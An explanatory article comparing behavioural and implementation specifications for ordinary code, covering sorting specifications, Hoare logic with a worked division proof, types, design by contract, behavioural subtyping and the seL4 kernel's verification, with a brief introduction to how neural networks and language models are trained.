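# Specifying Behaviour and Specifying Implementation: Ordinary Code Compared with Learned Components

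## What is the difference between specifying behaviour and specifying implementation?

A specification is a statement of what a program, or part of one, has to do. It can be a sentence of English in a comment, a document of hundreds of pages, or a description in formal notation that a tool can check. Teams use specifications to divide up work and to decide whether a finished part is correct. For most of the history of computing, people wrote every part of a program by hand. Much current software also contains learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The most common kind is the neural network. Whether anyone can specify a learned component the way programmers specify ordinary code depends on an older distinction between what code must achieve and how it achieves it.

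A behavioural specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs and leaves open how the program produces them. An implementation specification sets out the method, which may mean the algorithm, the data structures or the code itself. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used the phrase "logical firewall" for the behavioural kind in *A position paper on Software Reliability*. It separates the user, who may rely on the stated result without knowing the method, from the programmer, who may pick any method without knowing what the result is for. Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, writes both kinds, as he explained in the Communications of the ACM essay *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (2015). His test for a behavioural specification is that nobody should ever have to read the code to find out what it does.

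In *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, Meyer and Weber (2025) use elementary set theory to make this exact. They build a specification from a set and a relation. The set, Pre, is the precondition and contains the starting states that the program has to handle. The relation, post, is the postcondition and contains all the pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable result for the starting state x. A program meets the specification if, for every x in Pre, it finishes with some y such that (x, y) is in post. Their running example is the square root, where post contains the pairs of real numbers with y² ≈ x, and Pre contains the numbers from zero upwards. If Pre included all real numbers, no program could meet the specification, because no real number has a square near −4, for example. Meyer and Weber call such a specification infeasible.

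The postcondition is a relation and not a function because one input may have several acceptable outputs. For the input 4, both 2 and −2 satisfy y² ≈ x, though the person who asked for a square root may have wanted only the positive one. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a reading for a programming course, calls such specifications "underdetermined". Its example is a function that must return a position of a given value in a list. If the value is 5 and the list is [5, 7, 5], a program that searches from the front returns position 0 (programmers count from zero), one that searches from the back returns position 2, and both comply. The specification leaves this choice to the programmer, who makes it once, when writing the code, so neither program behaves randomly.

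The MIT reading describes every possible program as a point in a space, and a specification as a region of that space. A stronger specification is a smaller region. Careless wording can shrink the region by accident. If the author writes that the function "goes down the array until it finds" the value, readers will expect the lowest position, and the backwards search will seem to violate the specification even though the author didn't mean to exclude it.

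A specification can also be exact about a random process. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, give the example of a queue in which customers arrive at random at an average rate λ and a server deals with them at an average rate μ. The average time a customer spends waiting and being served is exactly 1/(μ − λ), but a tester needs many runs and some statistics to confirm it.

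### The sorting example

Sorting a list of numbers illustrates both kinds of specification. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, defines a sorting function as correct if, for every input list, the output is in ascending order and is a permutation of the input (the same elements with the same number of repeats, possibly in a different order). Neither condition specifies an algorithm, and the chapter gives the code separately.

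Given the input [3, 1, 2], the textbook's insertion sort starts at the far end with 2, inserts 1 to get [1, 2], and then inserts 3 to get [1, 2, 3]. Merge sort splits the list into two pieces, say [3] and [1, 2], sorts each piece by the same procedure, and joins them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front elements. It also ends with [1, 2, 3]. The number of steps in insertion sort can grow with the square of the list's length, while in merge sort it grows only slightly faster than the length itself. The two conditions don't limit the number of steps, so both programs pass.

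Without the rearrangement condition, a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list would meet the specification, as LiteratePrograms' *Insertion sort (ACL2)* points out. The empty list counts as being in order under the textbook's definition because it has no neighbouring elements that could be in the wrong order.

| Program | Output for [3, 1, 2] | In order? | Rearrangement of the input? |
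|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | [1, 2, 3] | yes | yes |
| Merge sort | [1, 2, 3] | yes | yes |
| Always return the empty list | empty list | yes | no |
| Return the input unchanged | [3, 1, 2] | no | yes |

The shortened specification is precise, because a machine can decide whether any given output complies. It is also incomplete, because it allows programs that no one who wanted a sort would accept. Adding only the requirement that the output be as long as the input does not help much, since a program that returns [0, 0, 0] for a three-item list would still comply.

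Even together, the two conditions are too weak for some uses. Suppose a clerk has an alphabetical list of employees and sorts it by department. The clerk probably expects the names within each department to stay alphabetical. Programmers call a sort with this property stable, and the two conditions don't require stability. *Class Arrays*, the documentation of Java's array library, requires it for lists of objects but doesn't require a particular algorithm, such as mergesort.

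Java's maintainers used that freedom when they replaced a modified mergesort with an algorithm named timsort. A reviewer on the OpenJDK mailing list noticed that the documentation still described the old algorithm, and remarked that correcting it was "not strictly necessary". Years later, in *Is Collections.sort(List) still stable (java 8, 9..)?* (2017), a user suspected that a Java sorting method had stopped being stable, and a developer answered that the specification had not changed on that point. According to course notes from the University of Washington, the library also uses insertion sort on arrays of fewer than 47 elements and other algorithms on longer ones. A caller cannot tell from the output which algorithm ran. The developers found the number 47 by timing the alternatives.

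### One layer's design is the next layer's requirement

Insertion sort is an implementation to someone who only wants a sorted list, but it is the requirement for a programmer asked to write an insertion sort, and the code is the implementation. That code is in turn a requirement for the compiler, which may produce any machine instructions that have the effect the code describes.

Meyer and Weber therefore give up the usual contrast between "what" and "how". An assignment, the instruction that stores a value in a variable, is implementation to the application programmer and specification to the compiler writer, so their theory uses a single definition for both programs and specifications. Carroll Morgan had done the same earlier, in a passage that *agile specifications* quotes, and he noted the drawback that some "programs" in this wide sense will not run. The objection to the contrast is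 fair, but the distinction is still usable if whoever draws it names the layer, because Meyer and Weber themselves keep the idea that one program can specify another.

What a proof shows also depends on the layer of the specification. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha proved that a piece of code computes the Fibonacci numbers, the sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. At least seven methods satisfy that specification, from plain recursion to one that uses matrices, so his proof did not show whether the code carried out the matrix method properly. Showing that required a separate specification at a different layer.

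In practice, the separation between specification and implementation describes finished documents better than the process of producing them, because implementation choices can change the specification. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, give the example of a stack, a store from which a program always takes the most recently added item first. If the programmer builds the stack on an array, it may have a maximum depth, and the specification has to change to allow for that limit. A programmer may also add a feature to the specification because the implementation already provides it. For example, reusing an existing pattern-matching routine for a text editor's search command provides wild cards without extra work, and the programmer may decide to promise them to users.

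### Correct with respect to what?

A program is correct only with respect to a specification. *Programming Without Refining* (2018) defines a program as correct with respect to a specification R if and only if its function refines R, which means that the program handles at least the inputs that R covers and, for those inputs, gives only outputs that R permits. For example, the last program in the table above, which returns its input unchanged, is incorrect as a sort but correct with respect to a specification whose precondition is that the list is already in order.

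*Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a set of course notes from Northeastern University, calls using code as its own specification a really bad idea, even though code is as formal as anything can be. The program would be correct by definition, however badly it served its purpose, and any later implementation would have to reproduce its accidental behaviour. The notes describe early versions of Windows, whose documentation left some system calls unclear. Programmers ran experiments to see what the calls did, and might find that a result appeared in two of the processor's registers when Microsoft had intended only one. They wrote applications that depended on such accidents. When Microsoft rewrote a call, these applications broke, and Microsoft ended up preserving accidental features for the applications it cared about.

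Engineers therefore check separately that a component meets its specification (verification) and that it is fit for its intended purpose, meaning that the specification was the right one (validation). These definitions follow the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The program that always returns the empty list passes verification against the one-condition specification but fails validation.

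Dijkstra made much the same distinction, calling the two concerns correctness and pleasantness, and explained why they need different methods. If a specification treats inputs and outputs as bare values, without their meaning for the user, one can in principle determine mathematically whether a program complies. Whether a compliant program is a good tool for the job depends on the setting in which people use it, which hardly anyone has described formally. He declined to call either question more important.

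Lamport's essay gives an example of the gap. He was writing a program to lay out TLA+ formulas on the page, and wanted it to align their parts as the user intended. Because no one can state precisely what a user intended, he wrote six alignment rules instead, which he found much easier to understand and debug than 850 lines of code. A program that follows all six rules is correct with respect to them, but by his own account it still does not always do the right thing.

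Proof can catch some mistakes in a specification. Software Foundations defines "in order" both by comparing each element with its neighbour and by comparing the elements at any two positions, and includes an exercise in proving that the two definitions agree. Agreement makes a mistake in either formula less likely, but it isn't evidence that the user wanted ascending order.

### Networks, training and language models

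A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of its pixels, and the outputs may be scores for labels such as "dog" and "bear". The network computes its outputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant (which also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1 and the constant 4, the sum is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, and the unit passes 2 on to the next layer. Engineers choose the network's architecture, which is the number of layers and units, how they connect, and which fixed functions they apply. Training then sets the weights.

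Writing f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on an input x, the usual form of training starts from random weights and a set of n examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ. A loss function ℓ measures how far the actual output lies from the desired one. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

At each step, the training program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights w become w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and η is a small step size. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the examples. When the loss is low enough, engineers usually freeze the weights and put the network to use. The examples thus help define what the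 network should do, as a written specification does for ordinary code.

A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that operates on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a score sᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

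In the first and longest phase of training, the examples come from ordinary text. The desired output at each point is the token that comes next in the text, and the loss is small when the network gave that token a high probability. Further training adjusts the weights so that the model answers questions and follows instructions. To produce a reply, the program that runs the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The number T is the temperature. When T is close to zero, the program nearly always draws the token with the highest score. At higher values, it draws less likely tokens more often, so the same request can produce different replies.

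A language model can also sort numbers. Stoica and colleagues compare a short Python program and its requirements document with a request to ChatGPT to put the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 in ascending order. The request contains both the task description and the input, and nobody writes a sorting program. The network runs instead. Its weights fully determine the arithmetic that turns the request into probabilities for the next token, and chance enters only when a token is drawn from those probabilities.

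## How do control flow, types and contracts let people check ordinary code?

A hand-written sorting program determines its output as fully as a network's weights determine the network's output, but the program is easier to check because it consists of statements, tests and loops that people can examine one at a time. In a talk in Cambridge in June 1949, parts of which Leroy reproduces in *How can we reason about software?* (2021), Alan Turing compared checking a program to checking an addition. Someone confirming that 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768 add up to 26,104 must do it in one sitting because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also writes down a total for each column (3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29 for the hundreds), the checker can verify the columns separately, in any order, and finish with one small addition.

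Turing wanted programmers to provide the same kind of help. They would write assertions about what the machine's memory holds at chosen points in the program, and the checker would confirm that each assertion follows from the ones before it. His example computed a factorial (the product 1 × 2 × … × n) using only addition, with one loop inside another.

In 1967, Robert Floyd turned this idea into a method for proving flowchart programs correct. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) describes it as the first fully formal method for doing so. Floyd attached logical formulas to the arrows of the chart and gave a rule for each kind of box. Applying the rule to a box produces a small logical statement. If all of these statements are true, each formula holds whenever the program reaches its arrow. Floyd expected that a programmer would need to supply formulas only at the entrances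 and at one point in each innermost loop. A machine could fill in the other formulas and try to prove the statements.

### Hoare's rules

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare applied the method to program text instead of charts. He introduced a notation that programmers now write as {P} S {Q} and call a Hoare triple. S is a piece of program, and P (the precondition) and Q (the postcondition) are statements about the values of its variables. The triple means that if P is true when S starts, Q is true when S finishes, provided it does finish.

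Each kind of statement has its own rule for proving a triple:

| Kind of statement | Triple to prove | What suffices to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | {P} x := e {Q} | P implies Q with e written in place of x |
| Sequence | {P} S₁; S₂ {Q} | {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q}, for some statement R |
| Conditional | {P} if B then S₁ else S₂ {Q} | {P and B} S₁ {Q}, and {P and not B} S₂ {Q} |
| Loop | {P} while B do S {P and not B} | {P and B} S {P} |

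The assignment rule works backwards from the result. Suppose 1 ≤ x ≤ 10 must hold after the statement x := x + 1. Replacing x with x + 1 in that condition gives 1 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 10, so x must lie between 0 and 9 beforehand.

Floyd's flowcharts already handled conditionals, but Hoare's 1969 paper has no rule for them. That rule came two years later. For example, this program puts the absolute value of x into y: if x > 0 then y := x, else y := −x. To prove that y ≥ 0 afterwards, one proves it for each branch. In the first branch, x > 0 and y = x, so y ≥ 0, and in the second, x ≤ 0 and y = −x, so y ≥ 0 again.

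To check a loop, a programmer shows that if the statement P is true before one pass of the loop's body, it is still true afterwards. If P is true when the loop starts, it is then true after any number of passes, including none. Programmers call P a loop invariant.

### Dividing by repeated subtraction

Hoare's example program divides x by y using repeated subtraction, stopping when less than y is left. It leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All variables are non-negative integers.

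```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

The invariant is x = r + y·q. When x is 17 and y is 5, the values develop as follows:

| Moment | r | q | r + 5·q | Is 5 ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 17 | 0 | 17 | yes |
| After the first pass | 12 | 1 | 17 | yes |
| After the second pass | 7 | 2 | 17 | yes |
| After the third pass | 2 | 3 | 17 | no |

The general proof has three steps. After the two opening assignments, r is x and q is 0, so r + y·q = x + y·0 = x, and the invariant holds at the start. Now suppose that it holds before some pass. The pass replaces r with r − y and q with 1 + q, and the new values satisfy

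(r − y) + y·(1 + q) = r − y + y + y·q = r + y·q = x

so it holds after the pass as well. Finally, the loop stops only when its test y ≤ r is false, which means r < y. The invariant is still true at that point. Together these facts give the postcondition: x = r + y·q and r < y. For the numbers in the table, that is 17 = 2 + 5·3 with 2 < 5.

The middle step also uses the loop's test. Hoare's arithmetic has no negative numbers, so subtracting y from r and adding it back gives r only if y ≤ r. The program subtracts only when the test has just passed, which means that y ≤ r.

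The invariant may be false partway through a pass. After the first r := r − y, r is 12 while q is still 0, so r + 5·q is 12. The rule requires only that the body restore the invariant by the end of the pass.

Hoare wrote out the whole argument in 12 numbered lines, each applying one axiom, lemma or rule, and admitted that such formal proofs are excessively tedious. Choosing the invariant takes more thought than applying the rules. For example, r ≤ x also stays true after every pass, but it is useless here because it doesn't mention q. The statement r = x is true at the start but false after the first pass (unless y is zero).

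### Termination

If y is 0, the test 0 ≤ r is always true, so the program subtracts 0 from r, adds one to q, and repeats this forever. Hoare's theorem has no precondition, so it covers this case. The theorem is still true, because a triple concerns only runs that finish. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires every run that starts with the precondition true to finish. Hoare pointed out that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes.

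Turing had already described how to prove that a loop ends: the programmer names a quantity that keeps decreasing while the program runs and cannot decrease forever. Apt and Olderog give a rule from 1976 that adds this to the loop rule. It requires a whole-number expression t, a proof that each pass lowers t, and a proof that the invariant keeps t from going below zero. For the division program, t can be r. The proof now needs the precondition y > 0 and a longer invariant: r ≥ 0, y > 0 and x = r + y·q. Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and a pass happens only when y ≤ r, so r never becomes negative. The loop therefore ends after at most x passes.

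Floyd had used the same program as an example in 1967, and he did require the divisor to be greater than zero. He based his measure of progress on x − q, which falls by one each time q rises by one.

A computer's whole numbers also have a largest value. On a toy machine that can hold only 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum 3 + 1 may halt the program, give 3, or give 0, depending on the design. Hoare based his proof on nine laws of arithmetic that hold under all three designs and for the infinite set of whole numbers, so the proof applies to all these machines. If a program relies on one design, he wanted its author to list that as a precondition. The proof also depends on the compiler and hardware following these laws, and researchers have since proved some compilers correct.

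### Why a finite proof covers infinitely many inputs

The proof doesn't use the specific values 17 and 5, so its three steps cover every x and y. Testing every pair can be impractical even when the number of pairs is finite. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

The proof can be short because the program text is short. The loop runs three times for one input and three million times for another, but its body appears only once in the text, so one argument covers every iteration. A conditional also appears once, and adds two cases. The proof can also use the tests that control these branches, because a fact such as y ≤ r or x > 0 holds for every input that takes the branch.

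Twenty conditionals in a row can still produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths through a program. A proof that states what is true after each conditional needs only 40 cases, two for each conditional, because both branches must establish the same statement and the next step can rely only on that statement. This depends on finding a statement that both branches guarantee and that is strong enough for the rest of the program. If later code behaves differently depending on which branch ran, the statement has to record that, and the number of cases can grow again.

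Someone proving a program correct can treat a call to a subroutine in the same way, using the subroutine's triple and ignoring its code. Hoare concluded that a programmer can always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness.

In 1971, Foley and Hoare proved that Quicksort meets both conditions of the sorting specification, order and permutation. Quicksort splits an array into smaller and larger elements, then calls itself to sort each part. The proof rule for such programs lets one assume the desired triple for the inner calls while proving it for the outer one. This is not circular because, in a run that finishes, the inner calls finish first and the innermost ones make no further calls.

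The method has a theoretical limit, which comes from arithmetic rather than from the rules for programs. Apt and Olderog describe Stephen Cook's proof that Hoare's rules can prove every true triple about simple programs with loops, if one may use every true statement of arithmetic and the notation can express the intermediate assertions. But no proof system can generate all the true statements of arithmetic. In practice, a verification tool may fail to prove a true condition, and a person has to add intermediate steps.

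### What a type checker guarantees

Few programmers write Hoare triples, but many rely on a simpler kind of proof, type checking, whenever they compile a program. A type is a label that limits what a value can be, such as "integer" or "list of integers". A function's type gives the kinds of its input and output, so a sorting function may have the type "list of integers → list of integers". Before the program runs, the type checker confirms that every call passes the right kind of value and uses the result as the right kind. It checks both branches of a conditional, regardless of which one a particular run will take.

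If the type system is sound, meaning it has no loopholes, passing this check proves that the types are right in every run. For example, no input can make the program pass a piece of text to the sorting function. As with the loop, the types are right at the start, and every step keeps them right. Many practical languages have loopholes. Java allows the special value null in place of a list, so a caller that expects a list may receive null instead.

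The guarantee leaves most of the behaviour open. A function from lists to lists may be the identity, which returns its input unchanged. It may always return the empty list. In most languages, it may also run forever. Richer types exclude more of these programs:

| Type of the function | Insertion sort | Return the input | Return the empty list | Return a zero for each element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
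| List of integers → list of integers | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| List of A → list of A, for every type A | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| List of n integers → list of n integers | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| List → permutation of that list, in order | passes | fails | fails | fails |

In the second row, the function has to work for elements of any type A and receives only the list and a way to compare two elements. It has no means of making a new A, so it can only rearrange, drop or repeat the elements it has. (Some languages offer ways round this.)

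A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. The division routine could require an integer y with y > 0 and guarantee that it returns integers q and r with x = r + y·q and 0 ≤ r < y. The checker must then prove y > 0 at every call, usually using an automatic solver. It would reject a program that divides a total by count, the number of items in a basket, because the basket may be empty. If the programmer puts the division inside "if count > 0", the checker accepts it because it can assume count > 0 within that branch, as in the rule for conditionals.

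Dependent types can mention values, such as the length n in the third row. The type in the last row amounts to the full specification of sorting, and a program of this type has to return a proof along with the list. The language that Software Foundations uses to prove its insertion sort correct can express such types. Checking them means checking a proof, which someone has to write. Ordinary types take much less work because they specify less of the behaviour.

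Norvell (2007) notes in *Liskov Substitution Principle*, a set of university slides, that most languages can encode only part of what callers expect, such as the types of parameters and results, and that programmers have to describe the rest in the documentation.

### Contracts between caller and component

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, wanted that remaining part inside the program, in a form a computer can evaluate. His *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) compares a routine to a courier service in Paris. The customer has to hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier has to deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, and the courier need not deal with a package that is too heavy or that the customer has not paid for.

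Preconditions and postconditions are contracts of this kind. For the division routine:

| Party | Obligation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Pass x ≥ 0 and y > 0 | Receive q and r with x = r + y·q and 0 ≤ r < y |
| Division routine | Return such a q and r | Need not handle y = 0 |

In Eiffel, programmers write the precondition after the word "require" and the postcondition after "ensure". A postcondition can refer to an earlier value. For example, the postcondition of a routine that adds an item to a collection can require the count to equal the old count plus one. If checking is turned on, the program evaluates these assertions whenever it enters or leaves a routine, and raises an exception if one is false. A call that divides by zero then stops at once with an error message, whereas Hoare's program would loop forever.

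If the contract itself is right, a broken assertion also shows which code contains the bug. A false precondition means the bug is in the caller, while a false postcondition means it is in the routine, provided the precondition was true. This saves much searching in a large program, where a wrong value may otherwise pass through a lot of code before anyone notices it.

Meyer argued against defensive programming, the common textbook advice to test for bad inputs everywhere, even if the caller has already tested for them. He objected that redundant tests add code, which creates more places for mistakes. His rule is that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an "if" inside the routine, never in both. The caller does not always have to test the condition either. If a program sorts a list and then calls a search routine that requires a sorted list, the postcondition of the sort already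 implies the precondition of the search.

Some assertions, called class invariants, apply to a whole class, which defines a kind of object's data and the routines that work on it. Meyer's example is a tree in which every node has links to its children and its parent. The invariant is that if a node has a left child, that child's parent is the node itself, and likewise for a right child. Every new object must satisfy the invariant, and it must hold again whenever a routine that outside callers can use ends. It may be false while the routine is running, just as a loop invariant may be false partway through an iteration.

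Checking at run time is weaker than proof, because it covers only the runs that happen, but it requires much less effort. It uses only a routine's inputs and outputs, so programmers can put similar checks around a component whose inner workings nobody can follow. A check can take much longer than the routine it checks. A binary search finds a value in a sorted list of a million items in about 20 steps, but confirming that the list is sorted takes 999,999 comparisons. Eiffel let developers choose how much to check, and by default it checked only preconditions. Meyer reasoned that developers have probably fixed most of the bugs in a released library, but not those in the new code that calls it.

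Contracts are harder to use when several processors share data. Suppose a precondition for adding an item to a queue is that the queue has room. A caller may check for room first, but another caller may fill the queue before the item is added. Meyer concluded that preconditions may need a different meaning in such programs.

In *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems*, Okumus, Ramic and Kugele (2025) examined 288 studies collected in July 2023. They described the theory of contract-based design as well established but not widely adopted in industry. Only two of the studies proposed contracts for learned components. One of these included a lane-keeping system for cars that returns to the last validated model if a new one violates its safety contract.

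### Hiding decisions inside modules

A class invariant is easy to maintain only if outside code can't break it. Suppose a class stores numbers in an array and keeps them in ascending order so that it can use binary search. If only the class's own routines can write to the array, a checker needs to examine only those routines and the code that creates the object. If any part of the program can write to the array, the checker has to examine the whole program, and do so again after every change.

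In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas gave a more general reason for keeping such details private. He compared two ways of dividing up a small system that reads lines of text, forms every version of each line that results from moving words from the front to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. The line "sorting by hand" also produces "by hand sorting" and "hand sorting by". The conventional design follows the order of processing, with separate modules for input, shifting words, alphabetising and output. All of them work directly on the stored lines, so every module has to change if a programmer changes how the system stores lines, for example because they no longer fit in memory.

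In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get a particular character or word. Only that module depends on the storage method, so it is the only one that has to change if the method does. Parnas advised starting with a list of design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and giving each module one of them to hide from the others. Floyd had used flowcharts successfully to guide proofs, but Parnas thought they were a poor guide for dividing a system into modules.

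Such a module needs a good behavioural specification, since its callers cannot see the storage method and have nothing else to rely on.

### Replacing one component with another

Programmers often replace a component without changing the code that calls it. In object-oriented languages, they can declare a new class to be a subtype of an existing one and then use its objects wherever the program expects the old type. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), required that any property one can prove about objects of the old type also hold for objects of the new one. In terms of contracts, a replacement may not demand more of its callers, or promise them less, than the original did. Meyer had earlier explained the same rule by comparing replacements to subcontractors, who must honour what the main contractor promised.

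The following Java classes compile without complaint but break the rule:

```java
class Sorter {
    // Returns the same numbers in ascending order.
    List<Integer> sort(List<Integer> numbers) {
        List<Integer> copy = new ArrayList<>(numbers);
        Collections.sort(copy);
        return copy;
    }
}

class UniqueSorter extends Sorter {
    // Returns the numbers in ascending order, without repeats.
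    List<Integer> sort(List<Integer> numbers) {
        return new ArrayList<>(new TreeSet<>(numbers));
    }
}
```

Suppose a caller finds the median of five numbers by sorting them and taking the third. For [1, 1, 1, 5, 9], a Sorter returns the list unchanged, and the median is 1. A UniqueSorter returns [1, 5, 9], so the caller reports 9. For [1, 1, 1, 1, 5], the UniqueSorter returns only two elements and the program fails with an error, which is easier to notice than a wrong median. The compiler can't detect the problem because both classes take and return a list of integers. UniqueSorter has a weaker contract, because its output need not be a permutation of its input.

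A replacement that has stricter input requirements is just as harmful. For example, a very fast sorter might work only for numbers from 0 to 999. It also compiles, but it fails when an existing caller passes 1500.

In the notation of Meyer and Weber, the old specification consists of Pre and post. A replacement with Pre′ and post′ is safe if Pre′ contains every state in Pre and if, for every x in Pre, each pair (x, y) in post′ is also in post. The second condition covers only inputs the old component had to handle. Suppose a routine requires x ≥ 0 and returns x. A replacement that accepts any x and returns its absolute value is safe. It returns 3 for −3, but no caller who kept to the old contract could have passed −3.

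Eiffel builds the rule into its notation. According to Meyer, a subclass can only add an alternative to the old precondition and a further requirement to the old postcondition. If Sorter's postcondition required the output to be a permutation of the input, an Eiffel version of UniqueSorter would have to meet that requirement too. With postcondition checking on, the first list with a repeated number would raise an exception, showing that the fault was in UniqueSorter.

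Whether a replacement is safe depends on the old component's specification, not on how its code happens to behave. Norvell's slides give the example of a bag, a collection whose "take" routine may return any of its elements. Either a stack, which returns the newest element, or a queue, which returns the oldest, can replace the bag, even if the existing bag has always returned the oldest element.

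Java's arrays are an exception to the rule. Java treats an array of strings as a kind of array of objects. Code that receives an array of objects may try to store any object in it, such as a number, but an array of strings is more restrictive because it accepts only strings. The compiler allows such code, so Java has to check at run time that each object fits the array it is being stored in.

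## How well is ordinary software specified in practice?

Hoare needed 12 lines to prove a three-line division program correct. Useful software runs to thousands or millions of lines, and few teams have proved a whole program of that size correct. One team did so for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the processor and memory and decides what other programs may do. A microkernel is a kernel kept as small as possible. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes this microkernel as the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its implementation is correct.

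### What the seL4 proof covered and cost

Klein (2009) reports that the team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification sets out the effect of each system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel. The executable specification adds the design, and the team generated it from a prototype in the language Haskell. The third description is the C code, 8,700 lines long. All three also exist in the notation of Isabelle, a tool that checks proofs:

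| Description of the kernel | Lines in Isabelle | Lines of proof linking it to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | none |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | 110,000 |
| C code | 15,000 | 55,000 |

The proof is 200,000 lines long, including libraries and other supporting material. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counted 7,500 lines of C as verified, excluding the code that starts the machine, which the proof did not cover. There are about 27 lines of proof for each verified line.

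The team linked two descriptions by defining a relation R between their states. For example, the specification might contain a list of waiting programs, while the C code has records that point to one another. R would then hold if following the pointers gives the same list. The team proved that whenever R holds and the C code takes a step, the specification allows a matching step after which R holds again. Once R holds, it therefore still holds after any number of steps, as a loop invariant does. The proof assumes that programs running on the kernel can do anything with the memory they can reach, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

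The team also had to prove more than 150 invariants. This took 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof, which connected the two specifications. One invariant is that if one object refers to another, the kernel can find the first from the second. Another is that only the idle thread, which runs when there is no other work, is ever in the idle state.

Klein notes that a type-safe language would guarantee some of seL4's simpler invariants, such as that a reference points to an object of the expected kind, but the team's tools proved many of these automatically. Most of the effort went into invariants about how seL4's own algorithms work. Klein also points out that a kernel written in a type-safe language may still try to use a null reference. It would then report an error instead of crashing at random, but it would still fail to do its job.

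Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. Klein expected that a team using the same methods for a new kernel would need eight person-years for code and proof together, twice the estimate for a conventional kernel of the same size.

Before the second stage of the proof, students using the kernel and programmers adapting it to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller on the Arm processor returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code tested for that value, but in one place it tested for zero.

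The specifications needed correcting too. The first stage led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design. Work on the C code later added 34 restrictions users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers. Swartout and Balzer's stack had gained a maximum depth in the same way. Even in this project, the specification was partly a product of the attempt to prove the code correct.

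Re-verifying finished code after a change can take a lot of work. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. Adding a new kind of single-use permission changed less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and re-verification took about a person-year.

### Bugs outside the proof

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, people have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel but no functional-correctness defects in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines. This is the developers' own count, but researchers who tried to break a different verified program had a similar result. Their study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, quoted on the same page, used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs and look for compilers that translated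 them wrongly. In early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, was the only one tested in which Csmith had found no such errors.

Klein concluded in 2009 that seL4 could never crash as long as the proof's assumptions held. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) announced a fix for a critical bug that could crash some verified configurations. Processors keep copies of recently used memory in a cache, and a program can request that the kernel synchronize the copies with memory. The kernel didn't check that the memory still had a valid address. If it didn't, the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the whole system stopped. All earlier versions had the bug, but only programs with particular permissions could trigger it.

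The theorem was still true, because the proof assumed that cache operations work properly. Klein's paper had listed this assumption and added that it held only if the kernel used those operations correctly. The developers had therefore named the area that contained the bug 17 years before they announced the fix. Listing an assumption does not prevent crashes, but it shows auditors where to look. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists cache handling, hand-written assembly code and start-up code among the parts that may still contain faults. On some processors the compiler is no longer on the list, because a tool checks the machine code it produces. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that developers audited code the proofs do not cover for the next release, and that the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the problems they fixed.

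The proof has grown with the kernel. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that it exceeded a million lines by 2022. Slides from the seL4 Foundation in 2024 list only 18 of 32 configurations as verified. Heiser reports that organisations use seL4 in security- and safety-critical systems. Neutrality, which joined the foundation in 2026, is building a cloud-hosting platform that relies on seL4 to isolate customers from one another. These projects put a small verified program underneath a much larger amount of ordinary software.

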